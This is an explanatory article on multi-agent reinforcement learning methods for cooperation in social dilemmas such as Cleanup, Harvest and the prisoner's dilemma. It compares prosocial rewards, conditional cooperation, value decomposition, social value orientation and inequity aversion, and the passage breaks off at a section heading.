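# Seeing other agents' rewards versus rewarding influence: two routes to cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

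## Social dilemmas and what it means to see another agent's reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment. If each agent has its own reward, an action that increases one agent's reward can harm the group, and agents that learn only from their own reward often settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off.

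Researchers have tried two broad approaches to getting agents to cooperate in social dilemmas. One gives agents access to each other's rewards, or has them infer those rewards. The other gives an agent extra reward for changing what the others do, which doesn't require access to their rewards. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) proposed this influence reward in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They considered not needing other agents' rewards a main advantage, because they thought it unrealistic to assume, as earlier methods had, that agents can view one another's rewards. How much this advantage matters depends on what viewing a reward means, which can be several quite different things.

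### Several learners in one environment

The usual formal model is the stochastic game, or Markov game. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five parts:

- a set of agents
- a set of states, where a state is the complete configuration of the environment at one moment
- a set of actions for each agent
- a reward function for each agent, the rule that assigns it a number for each situation and action
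- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and everyone's actions

At each time step, every agent picks an action using its policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability. The combined actions move the environment to a new state, and each agent receives its realised reward, the number its reward function yields at that step. This reward can depend on what the other agents did. In most of the relevant games, an agent sees only part of the state, typically a window of the map around itself.

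An agent tries to maximise its discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Jaques and colleagues used γ = 0.99, which means a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent. So an agent can have very little incentive to avoid damage that arrives late, even if it reduces the agent's own reward.

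The return an agent can expect also depends on every other agent's policy. While the others are learning, no agent faces a fixed problem.

### Why independent learners end up defecting

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is the smallest example. Two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the reward for the agent choosing the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
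|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the other agent cooperates with probability p. Cooperating then earns 3p on average, while defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. Defecting therefore earns 1 + p more on average, which is at least 1 whatever the other agent does.

An independent learner learns only from its own reward. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes such a learner as treating the other agent as part of the environment. If two of these learners play the game repeatedly, with no memory of earlier rounds, and both start out equally likely to cooperate or defect, each earns 2.25 a round on average. Each averages 1.5 when it cooperates and 3 when it defects, so both shift towards defecting. As p, the probability of cooperating, falls, both of these averages fall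 too, but defecting always earns more. The process stops when both always defect and earn 1 each per round.

Each adjustment a learner made raised its own payoff, given how the other was behaving at the time. Each ended up worse off because the other made the same adjustment, which an independent learner observes only as a worse environment.

An agent has two separate reasons to defect in this game, greed and fear. Greed is the incentive to exploit a cooperator, which earns a reward of 5 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. Fear is the incentive to avoid being exploited, since defecting against a defector earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) measures both as differences, which gives a greed of 2 and a fear of 1 here. In Leibo and colleagues' version of Stag Hunt, only fear is present. Mutual cooperation earns 4 and exploiting a cooperator only 3, so an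 agent that trusts its partner has no reason to defect. Chicken has only greed, because a defector does well against a cooperator but two defectors get the worst outcome of all.

### Dilemmas that unfold over many steps

In a matrix game like this one, cooperating is a single move. Leibo and colleagues objected that real dilemmas take time, that cooperation comes in degrees, and that people decide with partial information while watching what others have started to do. They argued that cooperation is a property of a whole policy. An agent also has to learn such a policy, and learning to cooperate may be harder than learning to defect.

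Their definition of a sequential social dilemma covered two players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended it to N players. Take a Markov game and two separate sets of policies, one labelled cooperative and one labelled defecting. Write C(ℓ) for the average payoff of the cooperators when ℓ agents cooperate, and D(ℓ) for the average payoff of the defectors. The game is a sequential social dilemma if three conditions hold:

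1. C(N) > D(0): everyone cooperating pays more than everyone defecting.
2. C(N) > C(0): everyone cooperating pays more than being exploited by defectors.
3. Fear, greed or both. Fear means D(i) > C(i) when i is small enough, and greed means D(i) > C(i) when i is large enough.

The notation is a little loose. C(0) has no cooperators to average over, so it has to mean the payoff of a lone cooperator among defectors. In the third condition, i is best read as the number of *other* agents who cooperate. On that reading, the prisoner's dilemma above meets every condition: 3 > 1, 3 > 0, 1 > 0 (fear) and 5 > 3 (greed).

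The two-player definition also requires that mutual cooperation earn more than taking turns exploiting each other (6 against 5 in the example). The N-player definition has no such requirement, so a game can qualify even if the group would earn most when some agents do the work that earns no reward and others collect the benefits. All these conditions also assume that the agents face the same payoffs. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) restates them for agents with different payoffs, requiring each agent to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

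To check whether a game is a social dilemma, researchers draw a Schelling diagram, which shows what one agent earns by cooperating and by defecting for each number of other agents who cooperate. Except in small games, researchers can't derive these curves by hand, so they estimate them by running policies and must decide which policies count as cooperative. Leibo and colleagues set a threshold on how often an agent attacked its rival. Hughes and colleagues instead changed the environment, for instance by making some agents unable to clean. Whether a game is a social dilemma is therefore an empirical finding about both the game and the policies chosen to represent cooperation and defection.

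Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal when defecting is the best choice in the short run and the damage comes later. Both standard test games fit this definition.

### Cleanup and Harvest

In the 2018 versions, five agents move around a two-dimensional grid, and each sees a 15-by-15 window. Eating an apple gives a reward of 1. Every agent can also fire a fining beam, and a hit subtracts 1 from the reward of the agent that fired and 50 from the reward of the agent it hit. Hughes and colleagues apply no penalty for a miss, whereas Jaques and colleagues describe the 1 as a penalty for firing. In both cases, a hit lowers the group's total reward by 51.

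Cleanup is a public goods game, in which someone has to make a personal sacrifice to provide a resource that everyone shares. Apples grow in an orchard, and waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map. At each step, new waste appears with probability 0.5 until waste covers 40 per cent of the river, at which point no apples grow. Below that level, apples grow faster the cleaner the river is. (The supplement to the 2018 paper gives the growth probability as 0.125 times the waste level, which would make apples grow fastest in the dirtiest river. The main text and later versions of the game have it the other way round.) Each episode starts with the river too dirty for any growth, so nobody earns anything unless someone cleans. Agents receive no explicit penalty for cleaning, but it takes time they could spend collecting apples.

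Harvest is a commons game with nothing to clean, in which agents are tempted to take too many apples. An apple regrows with a probability that depends on how many other apples remain within two squares, and a patch with no apples left never recovers. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster reimplementation of these and other games, uses lower regrowth rates than the original.

| Apples nearby | Regrowth probability, 2018 | Average wait in steps, 2018 | Regrowth probability, SocialJax |
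|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | 0 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 | 0.005 |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 | 0.025 |

An episode of the 2018 game lasts 1,000 steps, so thinning a patch from three neighbouring apples to one makes regrowth there ten times slower for a large part of the game. The agent that takes the extra apple gets a reward of 1 immediately, but the slower regrowth hurts the whole group.

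Independent learners still fail at both games with current training methods. In Guo and colleagues' runs, agents that learned from their individual rewards scored 0 in Cleanup, against 970 when all agents shared one common reward, and 67 against 420 in the open-map version of Harvest. The Schelling diagrams suggest that the agents fail because of greed in Cleanup and fear in open Harvest. In Cleanup, at least three agents have to clean before apples grow, but once enough of them do, another agent earns more by staying in the orchard. In open Harvest, an agent does best by cooperating if everyone else does, but a single defector can ruin the others' returns by stripping the patches, which makes the game closer to Stag Hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma. A method that works in Cleanup therefore need not work in open Harvest, or the reverse.

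Both games remain standard tests. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) randomly generates versions of them with hidden rules that the agents have to discover. The rules vary from paper to paper, so scores from different versions are not comparable. In the version of Cleanup in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), agents lose 1 reward for cleaning, and the penalty beam fines its target 50 and removes it for 25 steps. *Gossip Agents* (2026) uses a version of Harvest with a time-out beam and no fines. Agents learn to use the beam to remove rivals temporarily, and the apples last because fewer agents are left to eat them. A high score in Harvest is therefore weak evidence of restraint without knowing how the agents got it.

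### Collective return and equality

The most common measure of success is the collective return, the sum of all agents' environmental rewards over an episode. It excludes extra rewards that a method adds during training, such as a bonus for influence. Hughes and colleagues' formula also divides by episode length, but researchers report scores in the hundreds for these games, which only make sense as undivided totals.

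A total conceals who got what. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), which introduced several of the measures now in use, argues that no single number can track a group with mixed incentives, and adds among others a measure of equality. It uses the Gini coefficient, the standard index of income inequality. If Rᵢ is agent i's return, then

Equality = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

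The double sum adds up the gaps between all pairs of agents. Equality is 1 when all returns are the same, and with five agents it falls to 0.2 when one agent takes everything. Consider three invented outcomes for a group of five:

| Returns | Collective return | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 50, 50, 50 | 150 | 0.6 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 | 1 |

Moving from the first row to the second, as might happen in Cleanup if two agents took over all the cleaning, raises the total by half and lowers equality to 0.6. Moving from the second row to the third restores perfect equality, but three agents lose 46 each while the other two gain 4 each. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) reports the second pattern in a shared-resource game, where inequality was lowest after welfare had collapsed, because nobody got anything.

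Jaques and colleagues had the opposite problem. In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to collect apples, and the collective return was very high because one fewer agent was eating. They discarded those runs. They also trained agents on their own reward plus a weighted share of everyone else's. In Cleanup, every solution this produced with a collective return above 20 left at least one agent with no positive return. As an alternative measure, they multiplied the collective return by equality. This reverses the ranking of the first two rows in the table above, at 100 against 90, so which method ranks higher can depend on the measure.

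The equality formula works properly only if returns are not negative, and in these two games a few fines of 50 can easily push an agent below zero. For example, two agents with returns of 10 and −5 get an equality of −0.5, which has no sensible interpretation.

### Four kinds of access

When a paper reports that agents can see each other's rewards, it may mean any of the following.

An agent that knows another agent's reward function can work out what that agent would receive in situations that have never occurred. Planning around the other agent's incentives requires this kind of knowledge.

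**Reading realised rewards** means that the agent, or the code that trains it, receives the number that another agent just earned. This access is weaker because it gives no direct information about actions the other agent did not take. Hughes and colleagues used this kind of access. Their agents observe a smoothed record of every player's recent rewards at each step.

An agent can infer another agent's rewards by watching what it does and estimating what rewards would explain it. The estimate can be wrong, and different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour.

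**Seeing only actions.** The agent has no reward information and does not try to reconstruct any.

Knowing another agent's reward function does not always let an agent work out the realised reward. In Cleanup, all agents have the same simple reward function, but an agent that cannot see the orchard cannot tell whether another agent has just eaten an apple. A direct feed of realised rewards would give it that information.

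In a simulator, the training code has access to every agent's reward and can add one agent's reward to another's learning signal without showing it to the policy. Guo and colleagues' common-reward agents, for example, learn from the group's total reward but choose their actions from an 11-by-11 view of the grid. This access is needed only during training, and it is much easier to arrange in a laboratory that owns all the agents than between agents with different owners. Hughes and colleagues gave privacy as one reason a group reward may be unavailable in realistic settings, although their own method uses every player's rewards.

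A method that doesn't use other agents' rewards can still use their private information. The basic version of the influence reward relies on centralised training, in which the learning procedure reads the other agents' policies directly, and a policy is at least as private as a reward. A later version replaces this access with a model of other agents (MOA), a network inside each agent that predicts the others' next actions from what that agent observes. This version needs only the others' actions, though Jaques and colleagues supplied their agents with the latest actions as an input.

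### Caring about a reward and predicting from it

An agent that can see another agent's reward can use it in two ways. It can include the reward in the objective it maximises, or it can use the reward to predict how the other agent will behave.

The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference between including another agent's reward in the objective and only knowing it. Suppose each agent maximises the sum of both payoffs. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating yields a total of 6 and defecting yields 5. If the other defects, cooperating yields 5 and defecting yields 2. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other does, and the agent doesn't need to predict the other's choice. An agent that knows the payoff table but maximises only its own payoff works out that the other does best by defecting, and that its own best reply is also to defect. Knowing the other's reward function makes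 it no more cooperative than an independent learner.

Prediction can help only if the agent's current behaviour affects what the other agent does later, through repeated play or learning. Methods such as learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) use this effect by having an agent account for how its behaviour will change another agent's next learning step.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) makes a similar distinction. It puts prosocial rewards and inequity aversion (a penalty for earning less or more than others) under "other-regarding preferences", and LOLA and the influence reward under "other-influence". This sorts methods by mechanism, so it groups LOLA, which uses the other agent's reward, with the influence reward, which does not.

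Researchers often use "opponent modelling" for any method that takes account of other agents, but the strict meaning is narrower. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) define a model of an agent as a function that takes in some of the observed interaction history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action or its goal. The word "opponent" comes from early work on chess and similar games, and the other agent may well be a partner.

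Many of the methods that Jaques and colleagues describe as viewing others' rewards do not meet this definition. A prosocial agent adds other agents' rewards to its own, and an inequity-averse agent compares its reward with theirs. Neither has to predict anything about the other agents, and Hughes and colleagues list this as a strength because it lets their method scale to larger groups. The MOA version of the influence reward is opponent modelling in the strict sense, but it uses no rewards except the agent's own. The contrast between reward access and influence is therefore not the same as the contrast between agents that model others and agents that don't.

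| Method family | What it must observe of other agents | Uses their rewards? | Builds a model of them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | Nothing beyond its ordinary view of the environment | No | No |
| Prosocial reward | Realised rewards | Yes, to care | No |
| Inequity aversion | Realised rewards, smoothed over recent steps | Yes, to compare with its own | No |
| Shaping another learner (LOLA) | Reward function and policy, or estimates of them | Yes, to predict | Yes, of the next learning step |
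| Reward inference | Actions and the situations in which they occur | Yes, as estimates, for either purpose | Yes, of rewards or goals |
| Influence reward, basic version | Policies, through centralised training | No | No, it reads the policies themselves |
| Influence reward with an MOA | Actions | No | Yes, of next actions |

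## Agents that add other agents' rewards to their own

The simplest way to use another agent's reward is to add it to one's own. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define the prosocial reward for two agents as

Uᵢ = (1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ

Here Rᵢ is the agent's own reward, Rⱼ is its partner's, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 weighs both rewards equally, and one with α = 1 counts only its partner's reward. In a larger group, the average or sum of everyone's rewards takes the place of Rⱼ. With the sum, the agent's own reward counts for less as the group grows.

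The learning algorithm stays the same, with the partner's realised reward as its only extra input.

### How one prosocial agent can help in a Stag Hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer asked what a designer should do if they control only one agent and care only about that agent's payoff. They found that adding the partner's reward to the agent's own can still increase the agent's payoff, provided the game is a Stag Hunt. In the example below, the first number is the row player's payoff.

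| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunting stag together and hunting hare separately are both stable, because neither agent gains by switching alone. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, a selfish agent expects a reward of 4p from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so it hunts stag only when p is above 0.75.

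An agent with α = 0.5 averages its own reward with its partner's. If it hunts stag alone, it gets 0 and its partner gets 3, so the outcome is worth 1.5 to it. If it hunts hare while its partner hunts stag, the rewards are reversed and the outcome is also worth 1.5. Hunting stag is therefore worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p) and hunting hare is worth 1.5p + 3(1 − p), so stag is better when p is above 0.375.

For the general case, write h for the payoff from hunting stag together, g for hunting stag alone, c for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, and m for both hunting hare. The game is a generalised Stag Hunt if h > c ≥ m > g, and the threshold is

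p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c)

The threshold falls as α rises. If hare gives the same reward whatever the partner does (c = m), weighting both agents' rewards equally halves the threshold, which is then always below 0.5.

Their theorem shows that the basin of attraction of joint stag hunting, the set of starting beliefs from which the two agents end up hunting stag together, grows as either agent becomes more prosocial. If either agent's α reaches (m − g)/(c − g), hunting stag is at least as good for that agent as the alternative, whatever its partner does, and joint stag hunting is the only outcome that attracts the learners. In the example this threshold is 1, so an agent with α = 0.5 makes joint stag hunting more likely but does not guarantee it.

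Suppose each agent starts with a random estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that its partner will hunt stag. It takes the action that looks best, then moves its estimate a small fixed step towards what its partner just did. Two selfish agents end up hunting stag from 12.5 per cent of the possible starting points, compared with 38 per cent for one selfish and one prosocial agent (α = 0.5) and 72 per cent for two prosocial agents. The prosocial agent keeps hunting stag at estimates where a selfish agent would stop, which gives its partner time to learn that hunting stag is the better choice. When this works, both earn 4 instead of 3, so the prosocial agent gains even if we count only its own payoff.

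### What happened in the experiments

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this with policy gradient learners, which directly raise the probability of actions that earned more. Prosocial agents had α = 0.5 in the two-player games. The paper plots how often groups reached the good outcome without stating the rates in the text, but the pattern across games is clear.

| Game | Effect of prosocial agents |
|---|---|
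| Two-player matrix Stag Hunt | One prosocial agent helps almost as much as two |
| Five agents on a star network | Making only the central agent prosocial can greatly raise the chance that all hunt stag |
| Five agents, all connected | One prosocial agent has little effect |
| Weak-link game, five agents | Coordination stays poor even if all five are prosocial |
| Two-player Harvest | One prosocial agent helps, except when the risk is extreme |
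| Markov Stag Hunt | One prosocial agent helps little |
| Escalation and Escalation Pong | Payoffs improve gradually as agents become more prosocial |

In the weak-link game, each agent's effort reduces its own reward, and the project's success depends on the lowest effort any agent puts in. Effort above that minimum benefits no one, and when four partners explore at random, the minimum is usually low.

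The last three rows of the table cover many-step games that the agents learned from screen images. In Harvest, a different game from the five-player one described earlier, a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, while a mature one gives 2 points to both agents. Agents moving at random often pick mature plants by accident, so they discover that waiting earns more points. If one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too, and the prosocial agent's own payoff rises.

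In the Markov Stag Hunt, the stag chases the nearest agent and penalises any agent that meets it alone. Early in training, the agent being chased tends to run into the stag while its partner is elsewhere, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid the stag. In a variant where the stag fled, agents never learned to hunt it, even with moderate penalties. A prosocial reward can make the cooperative outcome more attractive, but agents still have to reach that outcome while exploring.

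### Why the argument fails in a prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, an agent that weighs both payoffs equally cooperates whatever its partner does. A selfish partner that has learned this defects every round, earning 5 each time while the agent earns 0. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma.

In the Stag Hunt, a selfish agent learns to join a committed stag hunter, because joining earns it 4 and hunting hare earns 3. But in the prisoner's dilemma it learns to defect against a committed cooperator, since it earns 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating.

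With these payoffs, no value of α makes the agent cooperate only with agents that cooperate back. It cooperates with a defector once α is above 0.2, but with a cooperator only once α is above 0.4. Between those values, it exploits cooperators and lets defectors exploit it.

Sharing rewards among all agents removes the problem. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) measures how much sharing a game requires by the game's self-interest level, which is the largest proportion of its own reward that each agent can keep while everyone still prefers to cooperate. For this prisoner's dilemma, it is 0.6. With n agents, the lowest possible value is 1/n, where each agent is in effect maximising the group's total reward. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games played over many steps.

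The same reasoning suggests that a lone prosocial agent would do better in open Harvest, where agents seem to defect out of fear, than in Cleanup, where they seem to defect out of greed. In Cleanup, it would probably clean the river while selfish agents ate the apples. In open Harvest, it might encourage restraint, but there is reason for doubt because one prosocial agent had only a weak effect among five connected stag hunters.

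### Conditional cooperation based on one's own rewards

To avoid exploitation, an agent has to make its cooperation depend on how its partner behaves. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, proposed a way to do this without observing the partner's actions or rewards during play. The agent, which they call CCC, has one cooperative policy and one selfish policy. It uses the cooperative one as long as its own average reward stays above a threshold:

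T = (1 − λ)ρ_CC + λρ_CD

Here ρ_CC is the average reward the agent gets when both cooperate, ρ_CD is what it gets when it cooperates and its partner defects, and λ sets how lenient the agent is. In the prisoner's dilemma, ρ_CC is 3 and ρ_CD is 0, so λ = 0.1 gives a threshold of 2.7. Suppose the partner defects from the start. The agent cooperates once, earns 0, and then defects, earning 1 a round. After ten rounds it has 9 points, but it needs 27 to cooperate. If the partner now starts cooperating, the agent keeps defecting and earns 5 a round. After eight more rounds its average rises above 2.7, and it cooperates again. Peysakhovich and Lerer compare the partner's cooperation during those eight rounds to giving flowers as an apology.

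The method has two proven long-run guarantees. If the partner always cooperates, both agents get the mutual cooperation payoff. If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's average payoff below the threshold, the partner can't average more than it would under mutual defection.

The method still needs several things:

- **The partner's reward during training.** The agent learns its cooperative policy by playing against a copy, with each player rewarded for both players' rewards.
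- **Simulated games.** The agent estimates its threshold from practice games between cooperators, and between a cooperator and a defector.
- **A game in which early events don't permanently change the average reward.** Five-player Harvest breaks this condition, because a patch with no apples left never recovers.
- **Enough time.** The more random the rewards are, the longer the agent takes to tell a defector from bad luck.

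So the method removes reward access from play but keeps it in training.

In Fishery, two agents catch fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. A young fish is worth 1, but if an agent leaves it alone, it swims across and becomes worth 3 to the other agent. CCC agents cooperated with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

Another experiment compared CCC with approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) in a version of Pong where a player who scores earns 1 point and the other player loses 2. amTFT watches each of its partner's actions and estimates how much the partner stands to gain from it. In a risky version of the game, the other player loses 20 points with probability 0.1 instead of always losing 2, so the average loss is the same. In the table, safety is what an agent earns against a defector, minus what a defector would earn in its place.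 Incentive is how much the partner gains by cooperating instead of defecting.

| Strategy | Safety, standard | Safety, risky | Incentive, standard | Incentive, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −18.4 | −23.6 | −12.3 | −12.8 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | −18.4 | −22.6 |
| CCC | −4.6 | −12.2 | 3.3 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −5.2 | −3.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

In the standard game, CCC does about as well as amTFT, which takes much more computation. In the risky game, 1,000 steps are too few for CCC to detect defection reliably, and a partner earns more by defecting against it. amTFT still works because it responds to the partner's action before the loss happens, but this requires seeing the partner's actions and estimating their value to the partner.

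### The lazy agent problem

A designer who controls every agent can avoid exploitation by training them all on the group's total reward. This worked for Guo and colleagues' common-reward agents in Cleanup. But a shared reward doesn't show how much of the total each agent caused.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls one result of adding rewards together the "lazy agent" problem. Suppose a football team of two learns from the number of goals it scores, and one player becomes the better shooter first. Whenever the weaker player shoots, the team does worse on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves. An agent can also get credit for something a teammate did out of its sight. This problem gets worse in larger groups, where most of the reward has nothing to do with any one agent's actions.

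Their remedy is to learn how to split the team's expected future reward into one term per agent:

Q(h₁, h₂, a₁, a₂) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂)

Each term depends only on what one agent has observed (h) and its action (a). Training adjusts both terms so that their sum predicts the team's reward, and each agent then picks the action that maximizes its own term. Across seven two-player tasks, this method clearly outperformed both a single central learner and separate learners trained on the team reward. But in the version of a fetching task with a single narrow corridor, one agent still became lazy unless both agents also shared network weights.

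Language-model agents trained on a shared reward still run into this problem, with one agent contributing almost nothing but getting equal credit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists it as a recurring failure. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reduced it partly by measuring each agent's causal influence.

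In a social dilemma, it is harder to tell whether a shared reward causes agents to take different roles. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where cleaning failed half the time. Pairs trained on their average reward ended up with one cleaner and one free rider in all ten runs, but so did selfish pairs. Sharing the reward increased cleaning, and the pair's total reward rose from 0.12 to 0.18 per step, while equality fell from 0.34 to 0.06.

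When Wei and colleagues combined concern for the other agent's reward with a preference for equal returns, both agents cleaned in nine of the ten runs and the total reached 0.31. In further runs that kept the preference for equality fixed, giving more weight to the other agent's reward led to more cleaning and a more even split of the work. But when agents gave almost no weight to their own reward, both the work and the returns were split much less evenly.

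### Social value orientation

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, suggested giving different agents different levels of concern for others. They used social value orientation (SVO), a measure from psychology that describes the balance between self and others as an angle. If rᵢ is an agent's own reward and r̄ is the average reward of the others, the current angle and the agent's learning reward are

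θ = arctan(r̄ / rᵢ)

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w|θ_SVO − θ|

Here θ_SVO is the agent's preferred angle and w sets how much that preference matters. At 0° the agent prefers to get all the reward itself, at 45° it prefers to get the same as the others' average, and at 90° it prefers the others to get everything. If it earns 4 while the others average 1, the angle is about 14°, and an agent that prefers 45° receives a penalty.

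The angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, so doubling everyone's reward leaves the penalty unchanged. An agent at 45° is penalised both for being ahead of the others and for being behind them, which makes it closer to an inequity-averse agent than to a prosocial one. Other researchers turn the angle into weights on rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) does this and tests such preferences with both true and estimated rewards.

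McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing groups of five for each episode. In uniform populations all agents had the same angle, while in mixed populations the angles varied around a mean. The agents played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with apples in separate patches. The table gives averages for some of the populations.

| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
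|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Uniform populations of altruists earned a high total reward, but a few agents got most of it. Because each agent was trained to increase the others' rewards, most specialised in working for the group and a few in eating the apples. McKee and colleagues call this a variant of the lazy agent problem, although here the agents that neglect their own rewards do the work.

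Their main result is that mixed populations had higher median returns than uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. They credit diversity, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Eight of the twelve uniform populations in each game were at 0° or 45°, where agents earned almost nothing in Cleanup, and there was no uniform population at 75° to compare with the best mixed ones. Mixed and uniform populations can be compared directly at 45°, where mixing made little difference to the total return in Cleanup and the gain in HarvestPatch was small relative to the variation between populations. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles was associated with higher median returns only in HarvestPatch, and mainly when the mean angle was high. The results are at least as consistent with the simpler explanation that agents do best when they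 care a great deal about others but keep some interest in their own reward.

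## Agents that are averse to unequal rewards

An inequity-averse agent dislikes differences between its own reward and other agents' rewards, whereas a prosocial agent values another agent's reward the same way whether that agent is richer or poorer than itself. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of inequity aversion in 1999, and it fits how people behave in many laboratory games. For example, most people who can share money with an anonymous stranger give away between 10 and 50 per cent, although they could keep it all. Hughes and colleagues adapted the model for learning agents in Cleanup and Harvest.

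### Penalties for being behind and for being ahead

In a one-shot game with N players, the Fehr–Schmidt utility of agent i is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, and the sums run over all the other agents. The weight α sets the penalty for earning less than others (disadvantageous inequity aversion), and β sets the penalty for earning more (advantageous inequity aversion). Hughes and colleagues describe these penalties as simple models of envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β for most people, though the evidence is mixed.

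In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier sections, an agent that exploits a cooperator gets 5 while its partner gets 0, so exploitation is worth 5 − 5β. Mutual cooperation is still worth 3 because the rewards are equal. An agent with β above 0.4 therefore prefers to cooperate with a cooperator. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5α and defecting is worth 1, so the agent defects. No weight on a prosocial reward could make an agent cooperate only with cooperators in this game. The game is effectively a Stag Hunt, since a β this high removes greed but not fear.

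If agents can't punish each other, the α penalty for being behind only increases the fear of cooperating with a partner who might defect. Suppose β is 0.6 and the partner cooperates with probability p. Cooperating is then worth 3p − 5α(1 − p), and defecting is worth 1 + p. With α = 0, cooperating is better when p is above 0.5, but with α = 1, p has to be above 0.86.

### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

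The one-shot formula doesn't work well in Cleanup or Harvest, because agents eat apples at different moments. Suppose two agents take turns, each eating an apple every other step. At each step, one gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, which is the same gap as when one agent eats an apple at every step and the other never eats.

Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards, or traces. Agent j's trace at step t is

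eⱼ(t) = γλeⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

At each step, the trace keeps a fraction γλ of its previous value and adds the new reward, where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. *Fairness over Equality*, which tests the method on agents with different payoffs, uses γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9. With these values, an apple's contribution halves about every six steps. The traces of the two agents that take turns differ by about 0.5, compared with about 9.2 for an agent that eats at every step and one that never eats.

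The agent's learning reward is its reward at that step minus the two penalties, with traces in place of rewards:

uᵢ = rᵢ − (α / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

(The 2018 paper has a misprinted index in the last term, but the one-shot formula makes the meaning clear.)

Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose five agents with these settings have traces of 10, 2, 2, 2 and 2. Each poorer agent is 8 behind the richest, so it loses 5/4 × 8 = 10. The richest agent is 8 ahead of each of the other four, so it loses 0.05/4 × 32 = 0.4. Eating an apple gives a reward of 1, so the richest agent gets 0.6 for a step in which it eats one, while a poorer agent gets −9.

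Because the trace fades, it measures an agent's recent rewards rather than its total. With the values above, less than 1 per cent of an apple's contribution remains after 50 steps. Two agents that swapped between cleaning and eating every 100 steps would share the work and the apples equally over an episode, but one would have a much higher trace than the other nearly all the time.

### The need for a common unit

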